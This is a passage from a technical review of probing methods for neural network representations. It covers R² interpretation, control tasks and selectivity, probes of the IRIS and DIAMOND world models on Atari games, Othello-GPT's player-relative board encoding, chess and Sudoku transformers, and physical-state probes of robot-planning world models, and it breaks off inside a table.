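With an R² of 0.85, a probe's typical error is 39% of the variable's standard deviation. With an R² of 0.58, it is 65%. If the ball's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 40 pixels in a 160-pixel-wide frame, a probe with an R² of 0.85 would typically miss by about 15 pixels, roughly the width of the paddle in *Breakout*. Halving that error would require an R² of about 0.96.

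R² has no lower limit. In an example from scikit-learn's documentation for *r2_score*, the true values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 3, 2 and 1. The squared errors add up to 8, compared with 2 for guessing the mean, so R² is $1 - 8/2 = -3$. A negative score on new data means that the probe predicts worse than guessing the mean would, but the hidden state may still contain the concept.

### Control tasks and selectivity

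A probe with enough weights can learn a concept from the labels instead of finding it in the hidden state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, a language model, to pick each word's part of speech from 45 tags. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on the random tags. A language model has no reason to encode these, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

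$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes look equally good if they are compared only on the real task. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

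A control task gives each word a random label and keeps that label in the test set, so the score measures how well the probe can memorize the labels. Shuffling the labels instead leaves no rule to learn, so even a very powerful probe should do no better than chance on new frames. A higher score is a sign of a mistake, such as duplicated data.

Games have no obvious equivalent of a word, since whole frames seldom repeat. Belinkov sees a similar difficulty with properties of whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a possible solution. Its probes predict whether a language model will solve a task when a hidden state from a chain of reasoning is copied into it. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the real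 labels among states from the same position. This preserves any advantage the probe gets from position, so the drop in score measures what it gains from other information. The drop averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In *Breakout*, a researcher could group frames by the paddle's position and shuffle the ball's position within each group. A probe that predicts the ball's position from the paddle's would do about as well as before, while one that decodes the ball's position directly would do much worse.

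Not everyone accepts the reasoning behind control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of random tags right, and questions the assumption that the probe alone accounts for such a score. Each random tag depends only on the word, which the hidden states help to identify. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proposes passing the hidden state through a "control function" and measuring how much information about the concept disappears, although Belinkov cites later work that found this criterion almost equivalent to the one based on control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to a receiver who already has the hidden states, which penalizes complex probes.

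High selectivity is evidence that a probe isn't relying on memory, but testing whether training put the information in the representation requires a comparison with an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo whose context-processing layers had random weights, and the linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6 points. This result weakens the claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, that high selectivity means the representation genuinely encodes the property.

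### Zhang's probes of IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang applied linear and neural-network probes to every layer of two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, using 10,000 frames per game from *Breakout* and *Pong*. In IRIS, the probes covered the encoder and embedding stages and all ten transformer layers. DIAMOND is built around a U-Net, which compresses an image in steps and then expands it again, with skip connections that carry detail from the compressing half to the expanding half. The linear probe was ridge regression with $\alpha = 1$. The table shows the best layer's R² in *Breakout*, averaged over five folds.

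| Variable | Raw pixels | IRIS, linear | IRIS, neural network | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.9989 | 0.9994 | 0.9987 | 1.0000 | 0.9994 |
| Score | 0.9998 | 1.0000 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 | 0.9998 |

Probes on both models scored higher in *Pong* than in *Breakout*. For the ball, linear probes scored 0.97 on IRIS and 0.98 on DIAMOND, and neural network probes scored 0.995 and 0.99. Zhang suggests that *Pong* is easier because it has no bricks and fewer objects. The published baselines cover only *Breakout*.

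Zhang calls the difference between the two probes' scores the "selectivity gap". It is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, so "nonlinearity gap" is a better name. The gap in IRIS never exceeds 0.06, and Zhang concludes that the representations are approximately linear. The gap looks larger when compared with the linear probe's error. Going from 0.85 to 0.91 removes 40% of that probe's squared error, and going from 0.97 to 0.995 in *Pong* removes five sixths. Either the hidden states contain a fair amount of information about the ball that a weighted sum misses, or the neural network probe computes some of it itself. A control task could have helped to distinguish these explanations.

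In DIAMOND, the gap in R² between the neural network probe and the linear probe varies widely across layers, which comparing only the best layers doesn't show. The gap is 0.04 at the bottleneck. At one decoder stage it is 1.18, because the neural network probe predicts the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.91 and the linear probe scores −0.27. Zhang attributes this to the skip connections, which mix information nonlinearly.

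Probes recover the ball's vertical position relatively poorly from both models. In IRIS, a neural network probe hardly improves on a linear one, so a more flexible probe doesn't seem to be the solution. Some of the labels may be wrong, since the game's memory can hold a value for the ball even when no ball is in play, but the published scores aren't enough to determine whether this explains the result.

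### How much the transformer contributes

Since raw pixels already give the paddle and the game score, the models' near-perfect results on these two say little.

In IRIS, the transformer adds little information about the ball's horizontal position, even though the pixel probe failed on it. A probe on the tokenizer (the encoder that turns frames into codes) already scores 0.83. The best transformer layer adds 0.02, which reduces the typical error from 41% of the spread to 39%. The score varies by only about 0.01 between transformer layers.

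One would expect a flat line like this even if the transformer did nothing with the ball's position. Training the tokenizer to reconstruct frames favours codes that carry the position, and the residual stream passes that information on unless a layer removes it. Most of the 0.85 is therefore evidence about image compression, which is only the first half of what a world model does.

Zhang interprets the result to mean that the tokenizer handles space and the transformer handles time. This is plausible, but as Zhang acknowledges, probes of single frames can't fully test it. The study didn't include a velocity probe, which would have been a natural test. In the *Breakout* rollouts that Micheli and colleagues show, bricks disappear when the model predicts a reward for breaking them, and the episode ends when the paddle misses the ball, so the network probably contains information about the ball's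 motion somewhere.

However, it may not have been present in these hidden states. Zhang gives the maximum possible attention entropy as 2.83 nats, which is the natural logarithm of 17, the number of tokens in one frame plus one action. The transformer may therefore have received only one frame at a time, in which case it could not compute velocity or use earlier frames to help locate the ball. This is an inference from one number, but it would also explain why the transformer added so little.

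Velocity probes are fairly easy to set up. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) trains separate probes for positions and velocities in simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and reports the errors in physical units. For IRIS, the test would compare a velocity probe on the latest frame's codes with one on a hidden state computed from several frames.

### Why the baselines fall below zero

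A probe trained on shuffled labels should score close to zero on new frames, because it can do no better than guess the mean. *RigidBench* (2026), which probes video generators for physical quantities, ran a shuffled-label test on an untrained network. A linear probe scored −0.007 and a neural-network probe −0.011. Zhang's shuffled-label scores in *Breakout* are between −0.49 and −0.53, and the scores for a "random model" are lower still, between −1.14 and −1.22. The paper doesn't explain them, so the explanation that follows is an inference from the published numbers.

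Least squares finds some pattern in its training labels even when they are random, and it finds more when it has more inputs. On new frames, the resulting weights only add noise. For $p$ inputs unrelated to the labels and $n$ training frames, the expected score is roughly

$$R^2 \approx -\frac{p}{n - p}$$

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that this kind of error grows without limit as the number of inputs approaches the number of samples.

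With 8,000 training frames and the 256 numbers of a single IRIS hidden state, the formula gives −0.03, whereas a score of −0.5 would require about 2,700 inputs. If the probe took the hidden states at all 17 positions, it had 4,352 inputs, and the formula gives −1.19, which is the average of the four random-model scores. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the random model's hidden states carried no usable information about the frames. In a trained model, hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so the ridge penalty would suppress many of the inputs. That could account for the less negative score of −0.5.

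The way the data is split into folds could also contribute. According to scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide, specifying a number of folds for a regression selects KFold, which by default splits the data into consecutive blocks. If the frames were in order of play, a test block could contain situations unlike any in the training blocks, such as a nearly empty wall, and meaningless weights cause the largest errors in those situations. Shuffling the frames first would avoid this, but it would again put near-identical frames in the training and test sets.

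These possibilities matter for the real scores too. The 0.85 would underestimate how well a linear probe can do if there were too many inputs or the test blocks were unfamiliar, and could overestimate it if the frames were shuffled.

Beating −1.21 shows little, because always guessing the mean scores zero. The random model also scored −1.14 on the paddle, which the pixel probe reads almost perfectly. Probes can usually recover more of the input than this from an untrained network. In the *RigidBench* test, a linear probe on the untrained network scored 0.388 with the correct labels, and a neural-network probe scored 0.769.

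A sound untrained baseline would probably still have scored low on the ball, so the ball result is likely to hold up. Anand and colleagues found that an untrained network averaged an F1 of 0.58 across their games on scores, clocks and lives, but only 0.19 on small objects such as balls, where guessing the most common value got 0.14.

The pixel probe's failure is also misleading because a weighted sum of pixels can locate the ball while it is in the open space between the bricks and the paddle. If each pixel there is weighted by its horizontal coordinate, the sum rises steadily as the ball moves right. Zhang takes the failure as a sign that the world models extract structure that isn't directly available from pixels, but the probe more likely overfit, since it had more weights than training frames. A fairer test would use cross-validation to choose the penalty separately for the pixels, an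 untrained copy of the model and the trained model, and would give each probe the same number of inputs.

### From a readable variable to a represented one

To get from "a probe reads the ball's position from IRIS" to "IRIS represents the ball's position", one has to accept several premises:

1. The probe works on games outside its training data.
2. It relies on the ball, and not on something that moves with the ball.
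3. It reads the position instead of working it out.
4. The position is readable because of what the model learned.
5. The model uses the position to make its predictions.

The first premise fails if the probe has only memorized neighbouring frames, so all frames from an episode should go in the same split. *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) divides its data this way before probing for the positions of a robot's gripper and a cube. Zhang may have split episodes across folds.

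A probe may also rely on the paddle. The shuffle within groups of frames would expose this, as would training the probe on a skilled player's games and testing it on a random player's. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of test on data that differ from the training data, because hidden states have so many dimensions that probes easily pick up spurious correlations.

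Selectivity addresses whether a probe reads a variable from the hidden state or computes it itself. The risk that the probe computes it is small for a linear probe with 256 inputs, but would be larger with thousands. Some researchers reject this concern altogether. Belinkov cites the argument that the most complex probe is best because it gives the best estimate of the information in the hidden state. That is right if the claim is only that the information is present. But the raw frame already contains the ball's position, so the more interesting claim is that the model has made it easy to read, and the argument doesn't help with that claim.

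The fourth premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a wide enough network can make almost any smooth variable linearly readable without training. In a simulation with two position coordinates, Kutluozen and colleagues showed that a linear probe on an untrained network reached an R² close to 1 once the network had about 100 hidden units. The basic control is to run the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, with a regularization penalty suited to that copy.

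They also propose running the probe backwards, to predict the hidden state from the true variables $z$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - W z - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

This measures how much of the hidden state's variation the variables account for. In the vision transformer DINOv3, object positions accounted for 18% of the variation after training and 2% before. When a probe trained on scenes in one visual style was tested on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. So training had organised the hidden states partly around position, but position did not account for most of their variation.

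In IRIS, the ball would probably account for very little of the variation in the hidden states, because they also have to describe the bricks, the paddle and the score. IRIS could therefore encode the ball's position and still have a low reverse score. A low score would rule out only the stronger claim that the position is one of the main directions along which the hidden states vary. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that a variable stored faithfully along a curve would also score low.

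Whether the last premise is needed depends on what "represents" means. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition requires a simple readout that the input doesn't already allow, but doesn't require the network to use it. In ordinary speech, information that plays no part in the network's predictions would hardly count as a representation, and a probe can't show whether the network uses the information. Belinkov describes an experiment with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy in which they trained language models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the hidden states. Another team removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's hidden states, and found that removing a property with a high probe score didn't always reduce performance much.

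World models can also differ in planning success even when probes read their states equally well. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares versions of LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task Push-T. A linear probe read the physical state with an R² of 0.90 from both the original and a version trained with additional objectives, but the original succeeded in 49.3% of planning attempts and the modified version in 92.7%.

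Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network matter for a concept. To test such a hypothesis, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the predictions change to match. Zhang attempted this by shifting IRIS's hidden states along the probe's weights.

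## How the choice of concept changes the result

A low probe score can mean that a network lacks the information, or that the researcher described the information in terms that don't match the way the network encodes it. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves. Probes that used a weighted sum of its hidden state did badly at predicting the colour of the disc on each square. When other researchers changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "theirs", the same kind of probe got almost every square right.

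### Two ways to label an Othello board

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, so anyone reconstructing the board has to work out which discs flipped.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. A version trained only on games that used three of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of just 0.02%, so memorization doesn't explain the result.

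They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network and added a new set of labels: mine, theirs or empty, where "mine" means owned by the player about to move. The table shows the share of squares each probe got wrong at its best layer.

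| Labels and probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty; linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white or empty; neural network | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, theirs or empty; linear | Not tested | 0.4% |

A linear probe with an error rate of 20% to 25% does about as well as one that recognises every empty square and guesses the colours of the rest at random. In the data that Li and colleagues used, 53% of squares were empty, so such guessing would be wrong on half of the other 47%, or 23.5% of all squares. Recognising the empty squares is easy, because a square is empty unless its name has appeared in the move list or it is one of the four that start full.

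Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form. Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation. Later papers sometimes confuse the two findings. For example, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) credits both papers with the linear result in one passage, then separates the findings correctly in the next.

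The baselines also need checking. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained network got at most 37% of squares right. Always guessing "empty" would do better, so the probe probably didn't train properly. The 73% that Li and colleagues got from an untrained network, using the colour labels, is more believable.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a stricter comparison. It places each score between a floor, which is what a chosen set of simple inputs can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

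$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

On Othello-GPT, Garg got an accuracy of 0.745 with colour labels and 0.986 with player-relative ones. The second score covered 92% of the distance from the floor, which is the accuracy obtained from simple features of the move list, to the ceiling. The ceiling should be 1 because the moves fully determine the board, which would put the floor at about 0.82, or roughly four squares in five. The network still improves on the floor a lot, but by less than a comparison with guessing "empty" would suggest.

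### Why the colour probe fails

Suppose the hidden state contains a number $m$ for one occupied square, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose it also contains a number $s$, which is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, the disc's colour is the product of the two:

$$c = s \cdot m$$

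| Player to move | $s$ | Disc belongs to | $m$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | Me | +1 | Black |
| Black | +1 | Them | −1 | White |
| White | −1 | Me | +1 | White |
| White | −1 | Them | −1 | Black |

If a black disc sits on the square for several moves without flipping, its colour stays the same while $m$ changes sign every turn.

A linear probe computes $w_1 m + w_2 s + b$ and outputs "black" when the result is positive. Getting both black rows right requires $w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $b > 0$. Getting both white rows right requires $-w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$ and $w_1 - w_2 + b < 0$, which add up to $b < 0$, so no weights get all four rows right. Some weights get three right, but the usual training loss penalizes confident mistakes. When the four cases are equally common, the loss is lowest with all the weights at zero, where the probe gives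 each colour a 50% chance.

A neural network needs only two hidden units to solve the problem:

$$c = g(m + s) + g(-m - s) - 1$$

As before, $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The neural-network probe that got 98% of squares right may therefore have computed the colours itself from two facts that the transformer encodes linearly.

The choice of positions matters as much as the choice of labels. If a researcher keeps only positions where black is about to move, $s$ never changes, so colour and ownership are equivalent and a linear probe for colour works. Othello-GPT therefore represents colour linearly within the black-to-move positions and within the white-to-move positions, but not across the two sets combined.

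The player-relative code suits what the network has to predict. Swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's, so one set of rules about "mine" and "theirs" covers both players. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's own earlier moves, or only to the opponent's. This supports the player-relative interpretation without relying on the probe.

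Nanda and colleagues describe black as "mine" on odd moves and white as "mine" on even moves in Othello, but this pattern reverses when a player has no legal move and must pass. Taking the labels from a rules engine is therefore safer than inferring them from the move number.

### Chess, and a probe for skill

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in records of 16 million chess games that people had played online. The larger model, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

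In chess, a linear probe classified each square into one of 13 states (empty, or one of six pieces in either colour) with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen followed the Othello result and trained separate groups of probes for white's and black's moves. On white's moves, "white" and "mine" are the same label, so the probes work whether the network encodes pieces by colour or relative to the player to move. The result therefore shows that the board is linearly readable once the side to move is fixed, but it can't confirm that the network uses a player-relative code. One could test that by training a probe on white's moves only and checking whether it works on black's moves with the colours swapped.

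Human games, unlike random ones, also vary in the skill of the players. Karvonen first probed for the white player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill, between turns 25 and 35. The average error was 150 points, but even a probe of an untrained network had an average error of only 215. Most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, so any guess near the middle was fairly close.

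He then changed the concept so that a new probe had to separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, leaving out everyone in between. It was 90.5% accurate on the 16-layer network and 69.3% accurate on an untrained one. This is better evidence that training made skill easier to read from the network, but it doesn't show that the network can distinguish a 1700 player from a 1900 player.

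"Skill" may not be the best name for what the probe detects, either. When Karvonen ran it on 4,000 games that began with 20 random moves, it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. This result is equally consistent with a network that estimates how good the players are and one that registers how strange the moves have been so far. Weak play and strange moves go together in ordinary games, so separating these explanations would take games in which strong players reach odd positions, for example from unusual openings.

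### Sudoku: rows, columns and boxes

In Othello and chess, researchers got good results by probing one square at a time. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found that this works less well for an 8-layer transformer they trained on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell, and special tokens mark events such as the end of the clues or the start of a guess. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely.

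They probed the hidden state at the token that marks the end of the clues, using three descriptions of the same grid:

| Question for the probe | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | 80% |
| Could this digit still go in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is this digit already in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

The last two rows of the table use stricter measures than ordinary accuracy. The candidate probes must get all nine digits right for a cell, and the group probes must get a digit's status right in all 27 rows, columns and boxes.

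The rules of Sudoku explain why the second and third descriptions go together. A digit can go in an empty cell only if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so a weighted sum of those three facts is enough to decide. The digit in a filled cell doesn't follow from them, because the 5s in its row, column and box, for example, may be in three other cells.

The directions of the probes' weights support this. Suppose the network has a separate direction for "there is a 5 in this row", and likewise for each column and box, and that these directions are perpendicular and equally long. The direction for "5 could go here" would then be minus the sum of three of them:

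$$v_{\text{cell}} = -(v_{\text{row}} + v_{\text{column}} + v_{\text{box}})$$

Two cells that share only a row would have one of the three terms in common, so their directions would have a cosine similarity of 1/3. Two that share a row and a box would have a similarity of 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and nearly zero for cells that share no row, column or box.

A perfect score is less impressive here than it looks, because a linear probe on the list of clues could also achieve it. A digit appears at most once in a row, so "there is a 5 in row 3" is the sum of nine yes-or-no facts about which clues are in the list. But a linear probe on that list could also name the digit in each filled cell, so this doesn't explain why the middle layers keep the digits present in each row easy to read but not the digit in each cell. Training seems to have favoured the facts that determine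 which moves are legal.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. When Kniazev and Fijalkow overwrote three of these directions to mark a digit as already placed, the network's top prediction changed in about 99% of cases at most layers. They also found attention heads that lower the scores of digits already present in a particular row, column or box. Disabling one of these heads raised the scores of illegal placements in its own region but not in a comparison region.

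The last layer contains 91 neurons that each respond when only one digit remains possible in a particular cell. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and 10 have two. When one fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by about the same amount. The earlier layers have already ranked the correct digit first in 98.8% of cases, so the neuron doesn't need to pick it out. In positions with two such cells, disabling the neurons for one of them cut the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 on average. That probability effectively shifted to the other cell's digit, whose score before conversion to a probability barely changed. The network itself seems to use the concept "only one digit remains possible". These results come from one network trained on one kind of puzzle, so it isn't clear how far they generalise.

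### Directions, shared structure or rules of thumb

The Othello result became evidence in a debate about the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can read a concept with a weighted sum of the hidden state's values and change it by adding a vector. Nanda and colleagues present Othello-GPT as a success for the hypothesis because an apparent exception turned out to be linear.

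A defender of the hypothesis can blame any failure on the choice of concept. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem. In their hypothetical example, a network that computes gravity has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The network represents distance nonlinearly, but it represents squared distance, which Newton's law uses, linearly. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on who is looking.

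Choosing the wrong description doesn't always lower a probe's score much. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe on that neuron would still predict the distance with an R² of 0.94. In the Othello example, where the sign flips every turn, the same kind of mismatch reduces the probe's accuracy to chance. A moderately high linear score is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has found the variable the network uses.

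Lee and Wattenberg later questioned whether a list of directions is a good enough account. With Fernanda Viégas, they point out that the linear probes for Othello amount to 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares. Nothing in that list records that "C4 is mine" and "C5 is mine" have something in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a probe that has one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state, and scores every combination as

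$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B\, f_c$$

where $B$ is a matrix that the probe computes linearly from the hidden state. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the separate linear probes. The square vectors also fell into an arrangement that resembles the board's rows and columns.

With 64 numbers in each square vector, such a probe could reproduce any set of linear probes, so its accuracy alone would not be evidence of shared structure. The evidence for shared structure is that 52 numbers were enough, a modest reduction, and that the arrangement of the square vectors matched a board that nobody had described to the network. The result is consistent with the linear one, because Lee and colleagues could recover the original probe directions from their own probe.

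Other researchers accept that the board can be read from the network but doubt that the network computes it by any general method. They think Othello-GPT uses a large collection of local rules of thumb. Singh and colleagues describe one neuron, found in earlier work, that pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This neuron's rule covers only one line of squares and isn't always correct, whereas a programmer would write one flipping rule for the whole board.

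To find out how common neurons that follow short rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, predicting its activity from the board state and the latest move. In layer 5, trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The rest may follow longer rules or take part in computations that no short rule describes. The count depends on labelling the squares "mine" and "theirs" rather than by colour. A rule such as "D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" needs two versions in colours, one for each player's turn, so fewer neurons might have looked simple with colour labels.

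Other evidence also suggests that the network doesn't follow a single procedure. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. It may use shortcuts when few empty squares remain. But editing the board representation in late positions still changed the predicted moves, so the network was using it there too.

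A model that relies on rules of thumb can still represent the board accurately, because many local rules can add up to the right answer. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to call this a "world model". The difference matters in practice for unfamiliar positions, where a patchwork of rules is more likely to fail. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a study of a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That version could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid.

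The top prediction of the championship network that Li and colleagues trained was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even their best neural-network probe got 9.4% of its squares wrong. Neither figure is near-perfect, so Cao and colleagues go too far when they take this network's inconsistency to mean that near-perfect board decoding can coexist with memorized patterns. The network trained on random games had far lower error rates and did not show the same inconsistency.

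Probing always starts from labels that a person has chosen. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to rely less on such labels in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and compared the features each model learned. They report up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised matching, and high similarity between the models' board features.

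Agreement between models is useful because researchers don't have to choose between "black" and "mine" in advance. But models trained on the same games could also agree because they learned the same statistics, such as which moves tend to follow one another. Yuan and Søgaard conclude that the models learn the board's layout, but a network could learn which squares are neighbours without tracking who owns each one. *MetaOthello* (2026) instead varies the game, training some networks on a mixture of rules.

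### Testing more than one description

When a linear probe fails, a sensible next step is to try a small neural network on the same labels. In Othello-GPT, this raised accuracy from 75% to almost 99%, which strongly suggests that the information was present in another form. But in IRIS, Zhang's neural-network probe was hardly better than the linear one at reading the ball's vertical position. Describing the position differently is therefore less likely to make a linear probe work there, although a larger probe might still recover the position.

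If the neural network does much better, the researcher can split the data by a variable that might change the encoding, such as the side to move, and fit a linear probe within each part. If the linear probes then work, that variable is probably part of the explanation. The environment's rules are a good source of other descriptions to try, such as "mine" and "theirs" in Othello, where the players are symmetric, or the rows, columns and boxes that constrain Sudoku. For a robot arm, a cube's position could be measured relative to the table or to a rotating gripper. Converting between the two involves multiplying positions by functions of the gripper's angle, so a linear probe may work for one and fail for the other.

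Trying many descriptions creates a problem of its own. If a researcher tests 20 descriptions that have nothing to do with the hidden states, each at the usual 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Dividing the significance level by the number of descriptions corrects for testing many of them. Another option is to choose the description on one set of games and report its score on a separate set. A third is to repeatedly shuffle the labels between games, rerun the whole search, and record the best score each time. The real result should beat nearly all of these scores. The search includes every layer and type of probe tried.

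Luck can't explain the Othello result, because chance would not raise accuracy from 75% to 99.6% across 1,000 new games. The more serious risk in a long search is finding a description that fits perfectly but is meaningless. For example, any random weighted sum of the hidden state is linearly readable by definition, and it will stay readable on new games. Researchers can reduce this risk by restricting the search to descriptions that follow from the environment's rules, without consulting the hidden states. They can also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and compare the best result from each.

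Garg recommends choosing the comparison based on the scientific question, independently of the probe scores. That is the right standard for a final test, but it is too strict for exploration, where a surprising failure often prompts a better description. A paper can include both exploration and a final test if it reports the descriptions that failed along with the one that worked. Karvonen published both the disappointing probe for chess rating and the successful probe that separated players into two skill groups, so readers can see how much of the improvement came from changing the question.

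## Reading physical state in models used for robot planning

A latent world model such as LeWorldModel turns each camera frame into an embedding and plans by comparing embeddings. Researchers can probe those embeddings for the positions and angles that a robot has to control, much as they probe IRIS for the ball in *Breakout*. They can also compare the probe results with how often each model's plans reach the goal. In several cases, models with more readable embeddings reach the goal less often.

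### The probing protocol

Several 2026 papers use a procedure from Maes and colleagues, who built LeWorldModel. Researchers train a linear probe and a small neural-network probe to predict each physical variable from a single embedding produced by the frozen encoder, using labels from the simulator.

The variables that the probes predict depend on the task. In Two-Room, a dot travels between two rooms through a door, and the probes predict its position. In the block-pushing task Push-T, they predict the agent's position and the block's position and angle. In OGBench-Cube, a simulated arm picks up and moves a cube, and the variables include the arm's joint angles and the positions and rotations of the gripper and cube. Maes and colleagues also tested planning on Reacher, an arm with two joints, but left probing on that task to later papers.

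They report the mean squared error and the Pearson correlation between the true values $c_t$ and the predictions $\hat c_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)(\hat c_t - \bar{\hat c})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)^2 \sum_t (\hat c_t - \bar{\hat c})^2}}$$

Correlation ignores constant offsets and errors of scale, so it can be high even when predictions are poor. For the agent's position in Push-T, a linear probe on DINO-WM had a correlation of 0.977 and an error of 1.888. The errors appear to be in units of each variable's variance, because probes that recover no information have errors of about 1. If so, this probe's R² was about −0.9, which means its predictions rose and fell with the true position but were less accurate than always guessing the mean.

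Papers also differ in how they train their probes. *GOLeWM* (2026) uses 2,800 frames and a ridge penalty of 1, while *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes 50,000 training embeddings and a penalty of one millionth. On OGBench-Cube, *PhyLatent* (2026) reports that the R² for LeWorldModel fell from 0.744 with all of the probe's training data to 0.268 with 1% of it. The type of probe can change which model looks better. According to *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), a linear probe read the block's angle more accurately from the original LeWorldModel, but neural-network probes did better on the faster version.

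### LeWorldModel's scores

Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM, which uses a frozen pretrained encoder, and with PLDM, which learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels using a seven-term loss. The table gives correlations for the linear probe, then the neural-network probe. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis.

| Task and variable | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
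|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, agent position | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 1.000 | 0.824 / 0.999 |
| Push-T, agent position | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.955 / 0.993 | 0.977 / 0.999 |
| Push-T, block position | 0.986 / 0.999 | 0.938 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.999 |
| Push-T, block angle | 0.902 / 0.990 | 0.745 / 0.972 | 0.979 / 0.995 |
| Cube, cube position | 0.997 / 0.999 | 0.985 / 0.999 | 0.991 / 0.998 |
| Cube, gripper position | 0.991 / 0.998 | 0.974 / 0.993 | 0.996 / 0.999 |
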